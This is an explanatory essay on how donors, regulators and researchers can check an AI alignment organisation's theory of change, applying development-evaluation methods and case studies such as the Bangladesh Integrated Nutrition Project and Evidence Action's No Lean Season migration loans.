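# How outsiders can check an alignment organisation's theory of change

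## What is a theory of change, and what would it mean to check one?

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its work will lead, step by step, to the result it wants. Aid agencies, charities and government departments write these accounts to plan their programmes, and evaluators later use them to find out which parts of a plan worked. The term spread from the evaluation of anti-poverty programmes in the United States. It also applies to organisations that try to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe, but their results are harder to check than an anti-poverty programme's because nobody can count the disasters their work prevented.

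### The parts of a theory of change

People define the term "theory of change" differently. For *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, Vogel (2012) interviewed staff at 25 development organisations. Some used the term for a map of the logical sequence from activities to results, while others meant a longer discussion of why change should be expected to happen that way. They agreed that a theory of change should include at least the setting, the long-term change and who benefits from it, the sequence of events that should produce it, the assumptions behind that sequence, and a diagram or short text summarising all of these.

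The names for the parts of a theory of change are more settled. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard reference in international aid, lists inputs (money, people and materials), outputs, outcomes and impacts. Outputs are the products and services the work produces. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs, often changes in how people or institutions behave. Impacts are the ultimate effects, including harmful and unintended ones. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for people who monitor and evaluate programmes, links these in a chain in which inputs are used to carry out activities, activities lead to outputs, outputs start to bring about outcomes, and outcomes eventually contribute to the impact.

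The difference between outputs and outcomes is important to an outsider. According to the glossary, outputs are within the control of the team doing the work. A competent team with enough money can more or less guarantee its outputs, but it can't guarantee outcomes because they depend on what other people do.

A causal link is one step in the chain, of the form "if we achieve this, that will follow". An assumption is something outside the organisation's control that must be true for a link to hold. For example, training nurses so that clinics treat patients better works only if the nurses stay in their jobs. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Government's guidance on evaluation, places assumptions between the steps of the chain, about who will take up what the programme offers, how their behaviour will change early on, and what benefits or unwanted effects that change will bring. It also recommends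 writing out a "negative programme theory", a list of all the reasons the steps might not happen.

### Where the idea came from

Evaluators had written about "programme theory" since the 1960s, by Vogel's account. The strand now called theory of change took shape in the 1990s at the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. Foundations there were worried about a new kind of programme, the comprehensive community initiative, which worked on schools, health care, social services and economic development in one poor neighbourhood at once. Evaluators could not randomly assign neighbourhoods to receive such a programme. If they only tracked local crime or unemployment, they could not tell the programme's effect from that of a factory closing or new residents moving in.

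The sociologist Carol Weiss, who helped found the field of evaluation, argued in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) that every social programme rests on a theory that doing A will lead to B, whether or not anyone has stated it. She argued that evaluators should spell out that theory in as much detail as they can, then collect evidence on each assumption to see which ones fail, and where. Sharon Rallis, a former president of the American Evaluation Association and once Weiss's student, writes that the article became a classic. Britain's Department for International Development was formally using theories of change by 2010.

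Weiss expected this to be difficult. Practitioners tend to work by intuition and may dislike analysing their ideas. Colleagues may discover that they hold different theories. Publishing a programme's assumptions is also politically risky, because it gives critics something to attack. Each of these gives an organisation a reason to stay vague, so outsiders should expect vagueness even where nobody has anything to hide.

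### Alignment organisations and the people who judge them

Here, an alignment organisation is a lab, team, nonprofit or public programme whose staff say their work makes advanced AI systems safer or brings them closer to what people intend. Some are departments of the companies that build the most capable models, others are independent, and a few belong to governments. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has authors from several kinds of organisation, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, universities, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

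Several groups have to judge these organisations without working for them or taking direction from them. Donors have to choose between research groups whose papers they may not be able to follow. Regulators have to decide how much to rely on a developer's own safety work. Other researchers have to decide which methods to build on, and may spend years working on the ones they choose. Most of these outsiders see only what the organisation chooses to release.

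Grant-makers in other fields have found it useful to ask for the reasoning behind a plan. *Why Theories of Change Matter* (2015), a University of Colorado working paper, lists problems that tend to emerge when organisers spell out their theories: claims without evidence, plausible rival explanations that nobody considered, a narrow range of viewpoints, and plans based only on strong feeling. The last problem is relevant to alignment, where many people do the work because they believe the stakes are enormous. That belief may be correct, but a donor can't use it to judge whether a particular plan will help.

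### Two chains side by side

A charity might hand out bed nets to prevent malaria, while a research team might study the inside of neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, so that developers can detect dangerous models. Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, so even their designers cannot directly see what they have learned. Researchers in this field, mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a model's behaviour by tracing the computations inside it.

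| Part of the chain | Bed-net charity | Interpretability team |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Buys nets and hands them out | Studies the inside of neural networks |
| Output | Households own nets | A published tool shows some of what a research model is computing |
| Early outcome | People sleep under the nets | Developers get the tool to work on their largest models |
| Middle outcome | Mosquitoes bite fewer people at night | The tool exposes a dangerous model that had passed ordinary tests |
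| Later outcome | Fewer people catch malaria | The developer repairs the model or holds it back |
| Impact | Fewer people die | Advanced AI does not cause a catastrophe |

Both chains have six parts and five links, and they look equally plausible on paper. They differ in the bottom row. An evaluator can count malaria deaths, because clinics and health ministries record them, and the number changes within a few seasons. The records may be poor, and a dry year may explain part of a fall in deaths, so the evaluator still needs a comparison with places that had no nets.

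The final result the interpretability team wants is that no catastrophe happens. If none does, the team's tool may have prevented it, another safeguard may have prevented it, or the models may never have been dangerous. There is only one world, so there is no comparison group for telling these explanations apart. The models that worry the team most may also not exist yet, so a year without a catastrophe now is little evidence about whether the plan works.

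The middle of the chain is uncertain too. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) sums up the field's hope as "understanding leads to control", but its example is conditional. If researchers could identify a circuit for deception inside a model, they could watch for it as it formed in training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets a sharper standard, calling for techniques that find and fix flaws better than "black-box" methods, which look only at a model's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the whole field to ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They write that it is not clear whether current approaches are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken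 understanding as a risk. A tool that wrongly cleared a dangerous model could be worse than having no tool, so this possibility is a candidate for the team's negative programme theory.

### Five things an outsider can check

Someone who asks whether a theory of change is "holding up" could be asking any of five questions, and they need different evidence.

One check is whether the account is coherent. This takes only the document and a critical reader, but an account can pass and still be false. *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* (Connell and Kubisch, 1998) proposed that a good theory of change should be plausible, doable and testable. Plausible means that evidence and common sense suggest the activities would lead to the outcomes, doable means that the resources to carry them out will be there, and testable means that the account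 is specific enough for an evaluator to track its progress. Development agencies check testability formally through what they call an evaluability assessment.

Another question is whether the organisation did the work, such as whether the charity delivered the nets, or whether the team ran its experiments and published the tool. The Magenta Book puts this under process evaluation, which covers how a programme was delivered, and treats the programme's effects as a separate inquiry. Delivery is usually the easiest thing to check, but it is also the thing people can most easily mistake for success.

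Outsiders can also check whether the promised results arrived. The charity may have said that most households would be sleeping under nets by the next rainy season, and surveyors can ask them. The interpretability team may have said that its tool would work on a model of a certain size by a certain date. Researchers can carry out a plan faithfully and still not find what they were looking for, so knowing that they did the work is not enough. This check is possible only if the organisation promised something definite beforehand.

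Checking whether each causal link holds is harder, because an outsider has to know what would have happened otherwise. If a developer uses the tool to catch a dangerous model, but ordinary testing would have caught it a week later, the tool added very little. The standard in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that a tool should beat the black-box methods, is in effect a test of this one link.

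Evaluators can rely on existing research for some links instead of testing them afresh. Weiss gives the example of programmes that help people stop smoking. Their evaluators measure only how many people quit, because medical research has already shown that quitting reduces illness and death. Similarly, a bed-net charity can rely on field trials for evidence that nets prevent malaria, and concentrate on whether people use them. The interpretability team has far less existing evidence to rely on, because nobody has a body of past cases that connects reading a model's internals to avoiding a catastrophe.

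The last question is whether the final result was achieved, and it is the only one of the five that requires the final outcome. An outsider can answer the other four in alignment as much as in malaria control, except that the link leading to the final outcome has to be judged from indirect evidence while that outcome can't yet be observed. Someone could observe the other four of the five links in the table, at least in principle.

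Keeping the questions apart also helps when things go wrong. The Magenta Book points out that if the expected outcomes fail to appear, process evaluation can help show whether the fault lies in the programme's design or its delivery. A donor should respond differently to a poor plan than to poor delivery of a sound one. A good final result is weaker evidence than it seems if the links before it failed, because the organisation may have been lucky.

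### Why the links should be written down

Suppose that an outsider thinks each of the five links in the interpretability chain is 80 per cent likely to hold, given that the ones before it have held. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about 33 per cent. Every step looked like a good bet, and the plan as a whole will probably fail. For the whole chain to reach 80 per cent, each link would have to be about 96 per cent likely.

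Weiss gave a longer example, a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people. She broke the idea that training leads to work into fifteen steps, including that young people hear about the course, sign up, attend regularly and learn the skills, that jobs exist in the trades taught, that employers hire the trainees, and that the trainees stay. If 80 per cent of young people got through each step, fewer than 4 per cent would get through all fifteen. Real programmes do not follow that arithmetic exactly, because the steps are not equally likely and some trainees would have found work anyway. But Weiss used the list to explain why benefits are usually so small, with employment in the best cases perhaps 5 to 10 per cent higher among participants. Policy circles hailed one San Diego programme as a great success when about 6 per cent more of its participants than of the control group had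 jobs after two years, though the gap had narrowed by the fifth year.

Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's links can make the plan look worse than it is. A critic can make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps without raising the probability of each one. If an 80 per cent link is split into two equally likely halves, each half should get about 89 per cent. The calculation also counts only complete success, though a charity that reaches half its villages still does some good. And a plan may have more than one route to its goal. Interpretability researchers might catch a dangerous model after training, or spot the danger as it forms and train it away. Two independent routes at 33 per cent each would give about a 55 per cent chance that at least one works, but these two share their early links, so the true gain would be smaller.

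The calculation is more useful for finding the link that matters most, and 33 per cent is not a forecast for any real team. If four links each have an 80 per cent chance of holding and a fifth has 20 per cent, the whole chain has about an 8 per cent chance, and further evidence for the four strong links will hardly help. A donor who has heard only the first and last steps cannot know that the weak link is there.

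The hardest part of a theory of change to describe is likely to be the middle. Connell and Kubisch found that people agree easily on long-term goals, because the goals are so broad, and can describe their first activities well enough. They have the most trouble saying what should happen in between and how it would lead to the goal. In Connell and Kubisch's example of school reform, research gave good support to the late link, from changes inside schools to better results for pupils. It gave much weaker support to the earlier claim that a community task force would bring about those changes.

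Connell and Kubisch wanted the links in a theory of change stated in advance, because they had observed that evaluators and programme staff are quite good at looking back and building a compelling story about why a result did or did not occur. Such a story is fitted to whatever happened, so the result cannot count against it. They also accepted that plans have to change as people learn. "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you" was a common reply when they asked what a programme expected to be doing in its fifth year.

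## How do development evaluators decide whether a plan can be tested?

Before paying for an evaluation, development agencies often run an evaluability assessment, which checks whether the programme can be evaluated. Joseph Wholey and other American evaluators began using these assessments in the 1970s, when many evaluations were finding no effect for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the idea. Some programmes had never been put into practice, and in others the people in charge disagreed about the goals.

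*Planning Evaluability Assessments* (2013), which the consultant Rick Davies wrote for Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), reviews 133 documents on such assessments. Davies calls a project evaluable in principle if its design, including its theory of change, is clear enough to test as it stands. It is evaluable in practice if the necessary data exist or the organisation has systems that can produce them. He says the assessor should also ask whether an evaluation would be useful to anyone.

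If a bed-net charity promises only to "empower communities", nobody can test its plan, even in principle. If the plan is clear but the charity kept no record of which villages received nets, nobody can test it in practice. If the charity's funder has already decided to renew the grant, an evaluation may be possible but pointless.

### What the assessor does

The assessor first agrees on which period, places and people the project covers. They then collect the documents, read the theory of change, find out what data exist and compare the work so far with the plan. Next, they ask staff, funders and other interested people what they think the project is for and what they would want from an evaluation. Finally, the assessor makes recommendations, which may include rewriting the theory. In practice these steps overlap, because the assessor finds people to interview through the documents and gets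 more documents from those people.

Checking whether a plan can be tested doesn't cost much. DFID's desk-based assessments took five days and cost £4,000 on average, while those with a country visit took about two weeks. Davies recommends giving the job to someone who neither manages the project nor will carry out the evaluation. A firm that hopes to win the evaluation contract has a reason to play down the difficulties.

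Davies combined the checklists of several agencies into one. These are its main questions, in shortened form:

| Area | Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Clarity | Has the organisation identified the final impact and defined the steps towards it? |
| Design | Relevance | Is there evidence that the intended beneficiaries need this? |
| Design | Plausibility | Does an unbroken causal chain run from the organisation to the impact? Is there time to achieve it, and has it worked elsewhere? |
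| Design | Validity and reliability | Does each expected event have an indicator that captures it? Would two observers agree on the reading? |
| Design | Testability | Can an evaluator identify the links that matter most to success? |
| Design | Context | Has the organisation stated what it assumes about other actors, and can it monitor those assumptions? |
| Design | Consistency | Do all the project's documents describe the same theory? |
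| Design | Agreement | How far do the people involved differ about the goals and how to reach them? |
| Information | Baseline | Did anyone measure the situation beforehand? If not, is there a workable plan to do so? |
| Information | Comparison | Are there data on a control group, and how does it differ from the people the project serves? |
| Information | Records | Do the records show who took part in which activities, and when? |
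| Setting | Demand | Who wants an evaluation, and what do they want to know? |
| Setting | Timing | Could the findings still influence a decision? |
| Setting | Risk | Can the people involved cope with negative findings? |

An outsider can answer most of the design questions from published documents alone. To answer the information questions, they need some cooperation from the organisation, because a list of indicators does not show whether anyone has been collecting the data.

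Some agencies turn the answers into a score. The Inter-American Development Bank required a minimum score before a project could go to its board. Davies is wary of pass marks, because some kinds of evaluation don't need a baseline or even a stated theory. He prefers to treat a low score as a measure of how difficult an evaluation would be, and the project's managers or evaluators then have to respond to that difficulty.

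A high score means that an evaluator will be able to tell if people do not behave as the theory predicts. As Davies points out, it does not mean that the theory is right.

### An assessment of two DFID policies

In 2012 DFID wanted to evaluate two whole areas of policy, its strategy for girls and women and its "empowerment and accountability" projects, which were meant to give poor people more power over their lives and their governments. Davies, Marriott and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluability Assessment for DFID's Empowerment and Accountability And Gender Teams*, reviewed more than 80 documents from projects in seven countries to see whether this was possible.

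They found that both theories of change were "currently unevaluable". The most common problem was that the links between events were unclear. The empowerment theory was a one-page diagram in which arrows joined one event to the next, but nobody had explained how each event would produce the next. The theory for girls and women was laid out as a house with four pillars, each with its own theory. For the pillar on economic assets, DFID staff had listed events at five stages without connecting them. The staff also did not know whether a project had to address all four pillars to succeed or whether one was enough.

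The data were also poor. DFID had started 270 projects in its 28 priority countries since the beginning of 2011. Its public website held a business case for 40 per cent of them, a logical framework (the standard table of planned results and indicators) for 39 per cent, and an annual review for only 9 per cent, though some projects were too new to have been reviewed. When the team searched DFID's other systems for 18 missing documents, they found five. DFID also could not reliably tell which of its projects belonged to either policy.

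Davies and colleagues concluded that neither area was ready. They doubted that anyone should test a diagram covering about a third of DFID's projects as if it were a single theory. They suggested treating it as a map and looking for real projects in which each step had happened as drawn. If nobody could find such a project for part of the diagram, DFID would know the map was wrong there.

### Measuring every link

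Once a plan is testable, an evaluator has to decide what to measure. The simplest design compares the final outcome for people who received a programme with the outcome for similar people who did not. This can show that a programme failed, but not why. *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (White, 2009) argues that evaluators should also test each link between the activities and the result.

Evaluators can test some links using facts alone. For example, they can find out whether food reached the right children by checking who received it. Other links look factual but need a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a government gives a school a grant, and receipts show that the school spent it on textbooks. If the school would have bought the textbooks anyway, the grant really paid for whatever the school did with the money it saved, which the textbook receipts don't show.

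White also wants evaluators to test rival theories. Managers of social funds, which pay for small projects that communities choose, argued that government agencies would learn from the funds' example. Critics argued that the funds took staff away from those agencies and bypassed their procedures. The World Bank's evaluators tested both accounts. The critics' account is close to the "negative programme theory" that the British government recommends, except that it came from the programme's opponents.

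White acknowledges a weakness in the method. Evaluators can often estimate a programme's overall effect with a strong design, such as a randomised trial, but to study the causal links within the programme they frequently have to rely on statistical models whose assumptions other researchers dispute. The evidence about why a programme failed is therefore often weaker than the evidence that it failed.

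### The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project

White's main example is a project that the World Bank financed in Bangladesh from 1995 to 2002, at a total cost of about 66 million dollars. It trained village women as nutrition promoters. They weighed children under two every month, plotted their weights on growth charts and enrolled those who were growing too slowly in a feeding programme. The promoters also advised mothers on diet and care. The planners expected most of the benefit to come from the advice, because even children in the richest fifth of families were malnourished. They promised to cut severe malnutrition by 40 per cent and moderate malnutrition by 25 per cent.

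The project's own monitoring data showed large falls in severe malnutrition, and the World Bank staff responsible for the project rated its outcome satisfactory. The Bank's separate evaluation department, which reported directly to the board, lowered the rating to moderately unsatisfactory in its *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (White and others, 2005).

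The two ratings differ mainly because the evaluators had a comparison group. They used propensity score matching, which pairs people in a programme with people elsewhere whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to have been in it. At the end of the project, moderate malnutrition rates in project areas and matched areas differed by 1.2 percentage points, and severe malnutrition rates by 0.2 points. A separate survey by the charity Save the Children had also found almost the same rates inside and outside the project. Malnutrition was falling all over Bangladesh because rice harvests and incomes were rising and rice was getting cheaper. Project staff saw this national trend in the monitoring data and took it for their own success.

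In 2005 the evaluators described the effect on child malnutrition as statistically significant but very small. White wrote in 2009 that the project had no significant effect overall, though the most malnourished children did benefit. By either account, the project fell far short of its targets.

The evaluators then went through the chain to find out where it had failed:

| Link | What they found | Did it hold? |
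|---|---|---|
| Families bring children to be weighed | 88 per cent of children came regularly, against a target of 64 per cent | Yes |
| Promoters enrol the right children for feeding | 69.8 per cent of eligible children were not getting the food | No |
| The food adds to normal meals | 32 per cent of women shared their supplement, and many others ate no more than usual | Partly |
| Mothers receive advice | Over a third of mothers whose children got food reported no advice | Partly |
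| Advice increases knowledge | Full participation raised the chance of knowing a given piece of advice by 10 to 23 per cent | Yes |
| Knowledge changes behaviour | 94 per cent of women knew to avoid hard work in pregnancy, and 53 per cent did so | Partly |
| New behaviour improves nutrition | Most women gained too little extra weight in pregnancy to affect birth weight much | Barely |

Several of these breaks cost very little to find. To learn why promoters were enrolling the wrong children, the evaluators showed four sample growth charts to ten promoters. None recognised the chart of a child growing normally, and they labelled most of the charts "dangerous". Ten people is a small sample, but the result fits the much larger body of data on who received food.

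The evaluators found another problem by reading anthropologists, who had written that in rural Bangladesh a woman's mother-in-law often runs the household and men do the shopping. They then used their survey to identify women who lived with their mothers-in-law, and found that in conservative areas these women took part less. Women in one focus group said they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died. The project had aimed its advice almost entirely at mothers. Its appraisal document mentioned mothers 35 times, husbands once and mothers-in-law once. Anyone who had asked the checklist's question about other actors could have spotted this problem before the project began.

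A funder who knows which links failed still has to decide whether they are worth fixing. The World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005) estimated that if the government had simply given rice to families with children, each life saved would have cost just over 2,000 dollars, half as much as under the project.

### Was the plan wrong, or did people carry it out badly?

A plan can fail because people did not carry it out properly (implementation failure), or because they did but its reasoning was wrong (theory failure). An evaluator who measures only the final outcome cannot tell which happened.

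A Kenyan farming programme is a fairly clear case of implementation failure. Research stations were supposed to pass new findings to advisers, who would pass them on to farmers. White reports that the programme had no effect on harvests. But the findings never reached the advisers, who were recommending methods that most farmers had adopted long before. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the new research would have helped.

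To separate the two kinds of failure, an evaluator can look at cases where one step happened and see whether the next followed. In Bangladesh, severely malnourished children who received the food gained weight, so the theory was right about them. Much of the trouble was that promoters had not enrolled enough of them. The evidence suggests that the theory was wrong about the advice, because many women had learned what the project wanted to teach them and still did not do it. Teaching them more thoroughly would not have been enough. White and Masset (2007) attribute this gap to constraints on the women, including lack of time. A poor woman with fields to work and children to look after may not have time to rest, even if she knows she should.

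The last link was also a theory failure. A mother's weight before pregnancy affects her baby's birth weight more than the weight she gains during it. The evaluators cite research on this from 1987, eight years before the Bank approved the project, so an outsider could have used published work to question the link without collecting any data.

Other faults are harder to classify. More than 40 per cent of the children in the feeding programme were not malnourished, partly because the rules admitted any child whose growth had slowed. Promoters would have enrolled healthy children even if they had read the charts perfectly. The admission rule was a design mistake, but from the outside the result looked like careless delivery.

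The evaluators blamed both poor implementation, especially the training of promoters, and the constraints on mothers. They blamed implementation partly because a similar project in Tamil Nadu, India, had apparently worked. White later wrote that no study of the Tamil Nadu project met modern standards of rigour, which weakens this argument. The growth-chart test is better evidence because it measured the promoters' skill directly.

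To make these distinctions, an evaluator needs records of what staff delivered and to whom, a test of whether staff could do the job, separate measures of what people learned and what they did, and outcomes for a comparison group. Comparing participants with people who stayed away is not enough, because the women who came to the sessions may have been keener on the advice from the start. The evaluator would then credit the sessions with a difference that already existed.

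### Choosing the test before seeing the answer

An evaluator who tests many links in many groups of people has many chances to find something encouraging. White gives the example of a researcher who looks for an effect in twenty arbitrary subgroups and counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it no more than 5 per cent of the time. Even if the programme does nothing, about one subgroup will appear to benefit. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

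1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. A researcher who reports only the successful subgroup can make a useless programme look good without inventing any data. For this reason, medical trials are required to define their subgroups before they collect data.

A pre-analysis plan applies the same rule to a whole study. Before researchers see the outcome data, they write down which outcomes they will measure, which groups they will compare and which statistical tests they will use. They then file the plan somewhere that records the date. Readers can later compare the plan with the published paper to see what changed.

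Registered reports go further by having a journal decide whether to publish a study before the researchers have any results. The researchers submit their question and method, and if the journal accepts, it commits to publishing whatever they find, as long as they follow the method. They then have much less reason to hunt for a striking result, and disappointing results are less likely to go unpublished.

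The Bangladesh project shows what can happen without a fixed test. Its planners promised to improve weight gain in pregnancy by at least 50 per cent in at least half of women. This was unclear, since the women pregnant at the end would not be the same as those pregnant at the start. The final evaluation team reworded the target as a gain of seven kilograms in half of women, but nobody knew how many women had gained that much before the project. The World Bank counted the target as met, although weight gain had improved at least as much in the comparison areas. There is no sign of bad faith, but the original promise was too vague to test, so someone had to choose a test later, when much of the data was already available.

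Researchers can also ask experts, staff and critics for numerical predictions before the results are known. People tend to feel that they expected a result all along once they know it, so researchers need these earlier predictions to see how surprising it was and whose judgement was better. The Bangladesh project would have been a good subject because British aid officials had doubted the approach from the beginning, while the Bank's planners were confident enough to promise large reductions. Nobody seems to have asked the two sides to write down what they expected the final survey to show.

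These devices can conflict with White's view of evaluation. He thinks theory should adapt to surprises in the data, and a rigid plan might have kept his team from following up on the mothers-in-law. In practice, a plan can allow unplanned analyses as long as the researchers label them. White says he got the idea from anthropology and then went to the survey, which makes it more convincing than a pattern he had stumbled on in the data. With a dated plan, readers would not have to take his word for the order. But a plan cannot make a test demanding, because an organisation can commit in advance to a target it was certain to reach.

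### How often theories are tested

Drawing a theory of change is much more common than testing one. White wrote in 2009 that evaluators accepted the theory-based approach in principle but few studies delivered what it promised, though he gave no count. Funders' interest was growing quickly at the time, and Vogel's review came about because DFID wanted its staff to use theories of change more consistently.

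Some theories go untested because people draw them for other purposes. Davies and colleagues note that a theory for a whole policy area can help staff explain the policy and persuade others of its logic. DFID's picture of a house with four pillars seemed to work well for this. A simple picture is easy to remember, but it may leave out the detail an evaluator needs.

Evaluations are often too flawed to test anything. Davies quotes Ruerd Ruben, who wrote in 2012 that two thirds of the evaluations of Dutch private-sector aid programmes could not be used. Ruben's reasons included vague objectives, missing baselines and theories that were too general.

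It is unclear whether evaluability assessments fix this. The only organisation Davies found with long experience of them was the Inter-American Development Bank, which assessed all the projects it approved in three different years. Designs improved somewhat after the first round in 2001, but by 2009 they were worse than in 2001 on eight of nine dimensions. The bank had doubled its number of projects by then, so the designs might have been even worse without the assessments. When the bank approved projects with gaps in their monitoring and evaluation plans, its reviewers found no sign in later loan documents that anyone had filled those gaps.

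## What happens in development when the evidence goes against a programme?

In 2019 the charity Evidence Action closed No Lean Season, a programme that lent poor families in northern Bangladesh the bus fare to look for work elsewhere. A large randomised trial had found that the loans did not make people more likely to travel, though this was only one of the reasons for the closure. Some funders praised the charity for acting on the evidence. Charities rarely do this so publicly.

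### The first trials

Every year, farm labourers in the Rangpur region run short of food between planting and the rice harvest, when there is little work and rice is expensive. There are jobs in other parts of the country, but many families never send anyone. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Under-investment in a Profitable Technology*, suggested that the risk was too great for these families. If a man spends the family's money on a bus ticket and finds no work, a family already short of food has even less money to buy it.

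In 2008 they tested this in 100 villages. They offered some households about $8.50, as a grant or an interest-free loan, if someone migrated for work. They gave other households only information about jobs, and left a control group alone. The money led 22 per cent of households to send a migrant who would otherwise have stayed at home. Those migrants' families spent 30 to 35 per cent more and ate 550 to 700 more calories per person per day. Three years later, with no further payments, people in the villages offered money were still migrating more than people in the control group.

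The researchers acknowledged a gap in their theory. They could not explain why so few families had saved up for a first trip in better months, when their model implied that families should have been able to.

Several more trials followed. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) compares most of them. The table also includes an unpublished trial from 2013, a year of strikes and political violence.

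| Year | Households offered money | Effect on the share of households sending a migrant |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | Up 22 percentage points |
| 2013 | Unpublished | No significant effect |
| 2014 | 5,764 | Up 25 points where 14 per cent of eligible households got offers, 40 points where 70 per cent did |
| 2017 | About 158,000 | Up 4 points in the original districts, too little to tell from zero |
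| 2018 | About 144,000 | Up 12 points in the original districts, no effect in new ones |

### The money came before the large trial

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, had been interested in the idea since 2013. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with GiveWell, paid for much of the early development. Evidence Action then expanded the programme from about 16,000 households in 2016 to about 158,000 in 2017.

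It planned a randomised trial of the expanded programme, but GiveWell did not wait for the results. GiveWell (2017) had written in February that the existing evidence might be enough to make No Lean Season a top charity by the end of the year. GiveWell named it a top charity that November, estimating that the programme did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. Good Ventures lists an $11.5 million grant that followed from this status.

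There was a case for moving early, because two of the three small trials had found large benefits and each year of delay would have meant another hungry season for families the loans might have helped. But moving early also meant that a charity, a foundation and a recommender had all publicly backed the programme before the results of the most relevant test came in.

### The trial at scale

A local microfinance organisation made the loans through its branch offices. The researchers randomly chose which branches would take part and then which of the surrounding villages would be offered loans. They compared these villages with villages served by branches that made no loans. They had also registered a pre-analysis plan, so a bad result would have been hard to hide.

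*No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) reported that households in villages with offers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to send a migrant, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to 8 points, which rules out effects close to those found in 2008 and 2014. The summary also reported no significant effect on income, food spending or calories.

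GiveWell had, in effect, made a forecast of the trial's result. According to its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, it had assumed that the programme at scale would produce 80 per cent of the extra migration seen in the 2014 villages with the most offers, or about 32 points given the 40-point effect in the table. After the trial it lowered the figure to 40 per cent, or about 16 points, which halved its estimate of the programme's value for money. In November 2018 it took No Lean Season off its list of top charities, with Evidence Action's agreement.

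Both percentages were judgements, and GiveWell described the first as an educated guess. The second was fairly close for the original districts, where the next trial found 12 points, but much too high for the new ones.

GiveWell's staff had also recorded forecasts of their own decisions. In *Evidence Action — No Lean Season (March 2016 grant)* (2016), they gave the programme a 15 per cent chance of being a top charity in 2017. By December 2016, according to GiveWell (2017), they had raised this to 65 per cent. The programme did become a top charity, but that shows only that staff had become better at predicting their own decisions, because the forecast was not about whether the loans would work at scale.

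### What had been agreed in advance

Evidence Action had committed itself to the test in early 2016, when it told GiveWell that it would ask other donors for funding for later years on condition that the second year, the year of the trial, went well. GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Karen Levy and Guillaume Kroll* (2016) records that the trial was meant to test whether the loans would lead people to migrate when offered at scale, and whether families would consume more as a result. GiveWell's *Conversations with Evidence Action, February 10 and 13, 2017* (2017) adds that faster growth depended on evidence that the programme worked at large scale.

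None of these conditions included a number. Everyone had agreed on the test, but not on what to do if the programme failed it. *No Lean Season 2017-2019 Pre-Analysis Plan* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019) has no section on which results should end the programme.

After the first bad result, Evidence Action's staff suspected that the problem was how the loans had been delivered, so they changed the delivery and ran a second large trial in 2018. They also stopped raising money for the programme. NPR's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money* (2019) reported a firmer commitment, that Evidence Action would seek no new funding unless it could identify the problem and fix it. This was an exit criterion, a condition for stopping stated in advance, but Evidence Action set it only after the first bad result, and it covered only new money.

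### Who closed it, and why then

Evidence Action never got to apply that rule. In February 2019 its leaders heard allegations that someone had forged the government's approval for the programme and that an official had then asked for a bribe. They ended the contract with their local partner and hired outside investigators, who could not corroborate any bribe. The partner did not fully cooperate with the investigation.

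Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons for closing the programme: the 2017 results and the loss of its partner. The charity estimated that rebuilding might take one to two years and decided that the effort would do more good elsewhere. It said it was not claiming that migration subsidies don't work. Evidence Action made the decision itself, and GiveWell agreed.

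The timing suggests that the partner's departure mattered a great deal. Researchers were still collecting data for the second trial when Evidence Action announced the closure in June 2019. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, losing the partner "tipped the balance" and led Evidence Action to decide before the new results arrived. An accident in January 2019 had killed five migrants from families in the programme, four of them aged 15 to 17, but both organisations say it did not influence the decision.

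If the partner had stayed, Evidence Action would have faced a harder choice. The 2018 trial found a moderate effect in the old districts and none in the new ones. Under the rule NPR reported, people could have argued about whether that result counted as fixing the problem.

Closing the programme harmed Evidence Action less than it would have harmed many charities. GiveWell still recommended two of its other programmes, and a GiveWell staff member told NPR that Evidence Action's openness made them trust it more. For an organisation with only one programme, the same decision would have meant closing down. A critic writing for On Think Tanks thought the praise was undeserved, arguing that Evidence Action did not seem to have accepted responsibility for what went wrong.

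### Why the loans stopped working

The 2017 result could have come from a failure of implementation or a failure of the theory. In their 2018 summary, Bryan and colleagues considered several explanations, including severe floods, poor targeting by loan officers and a real effect that disappears at scale. They warned that the evidence for all of these explanations was weak because they had thought of them only after seeing the results.

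Five years later, Mitchell and colleagues made a stronger case that the loans were poorly targeted. The loans help only families who would not otherwise have sent a migrant. Loan officers can't easily identify these families, though they can see who is already preparing to leave. The organisation judged its officers by how many loans they made, and The Economist's *More is less* reported that many officers seem to have had a target of 450 migrants each. The quickest way to reach such a target is to lend to people who would have gone anyway.

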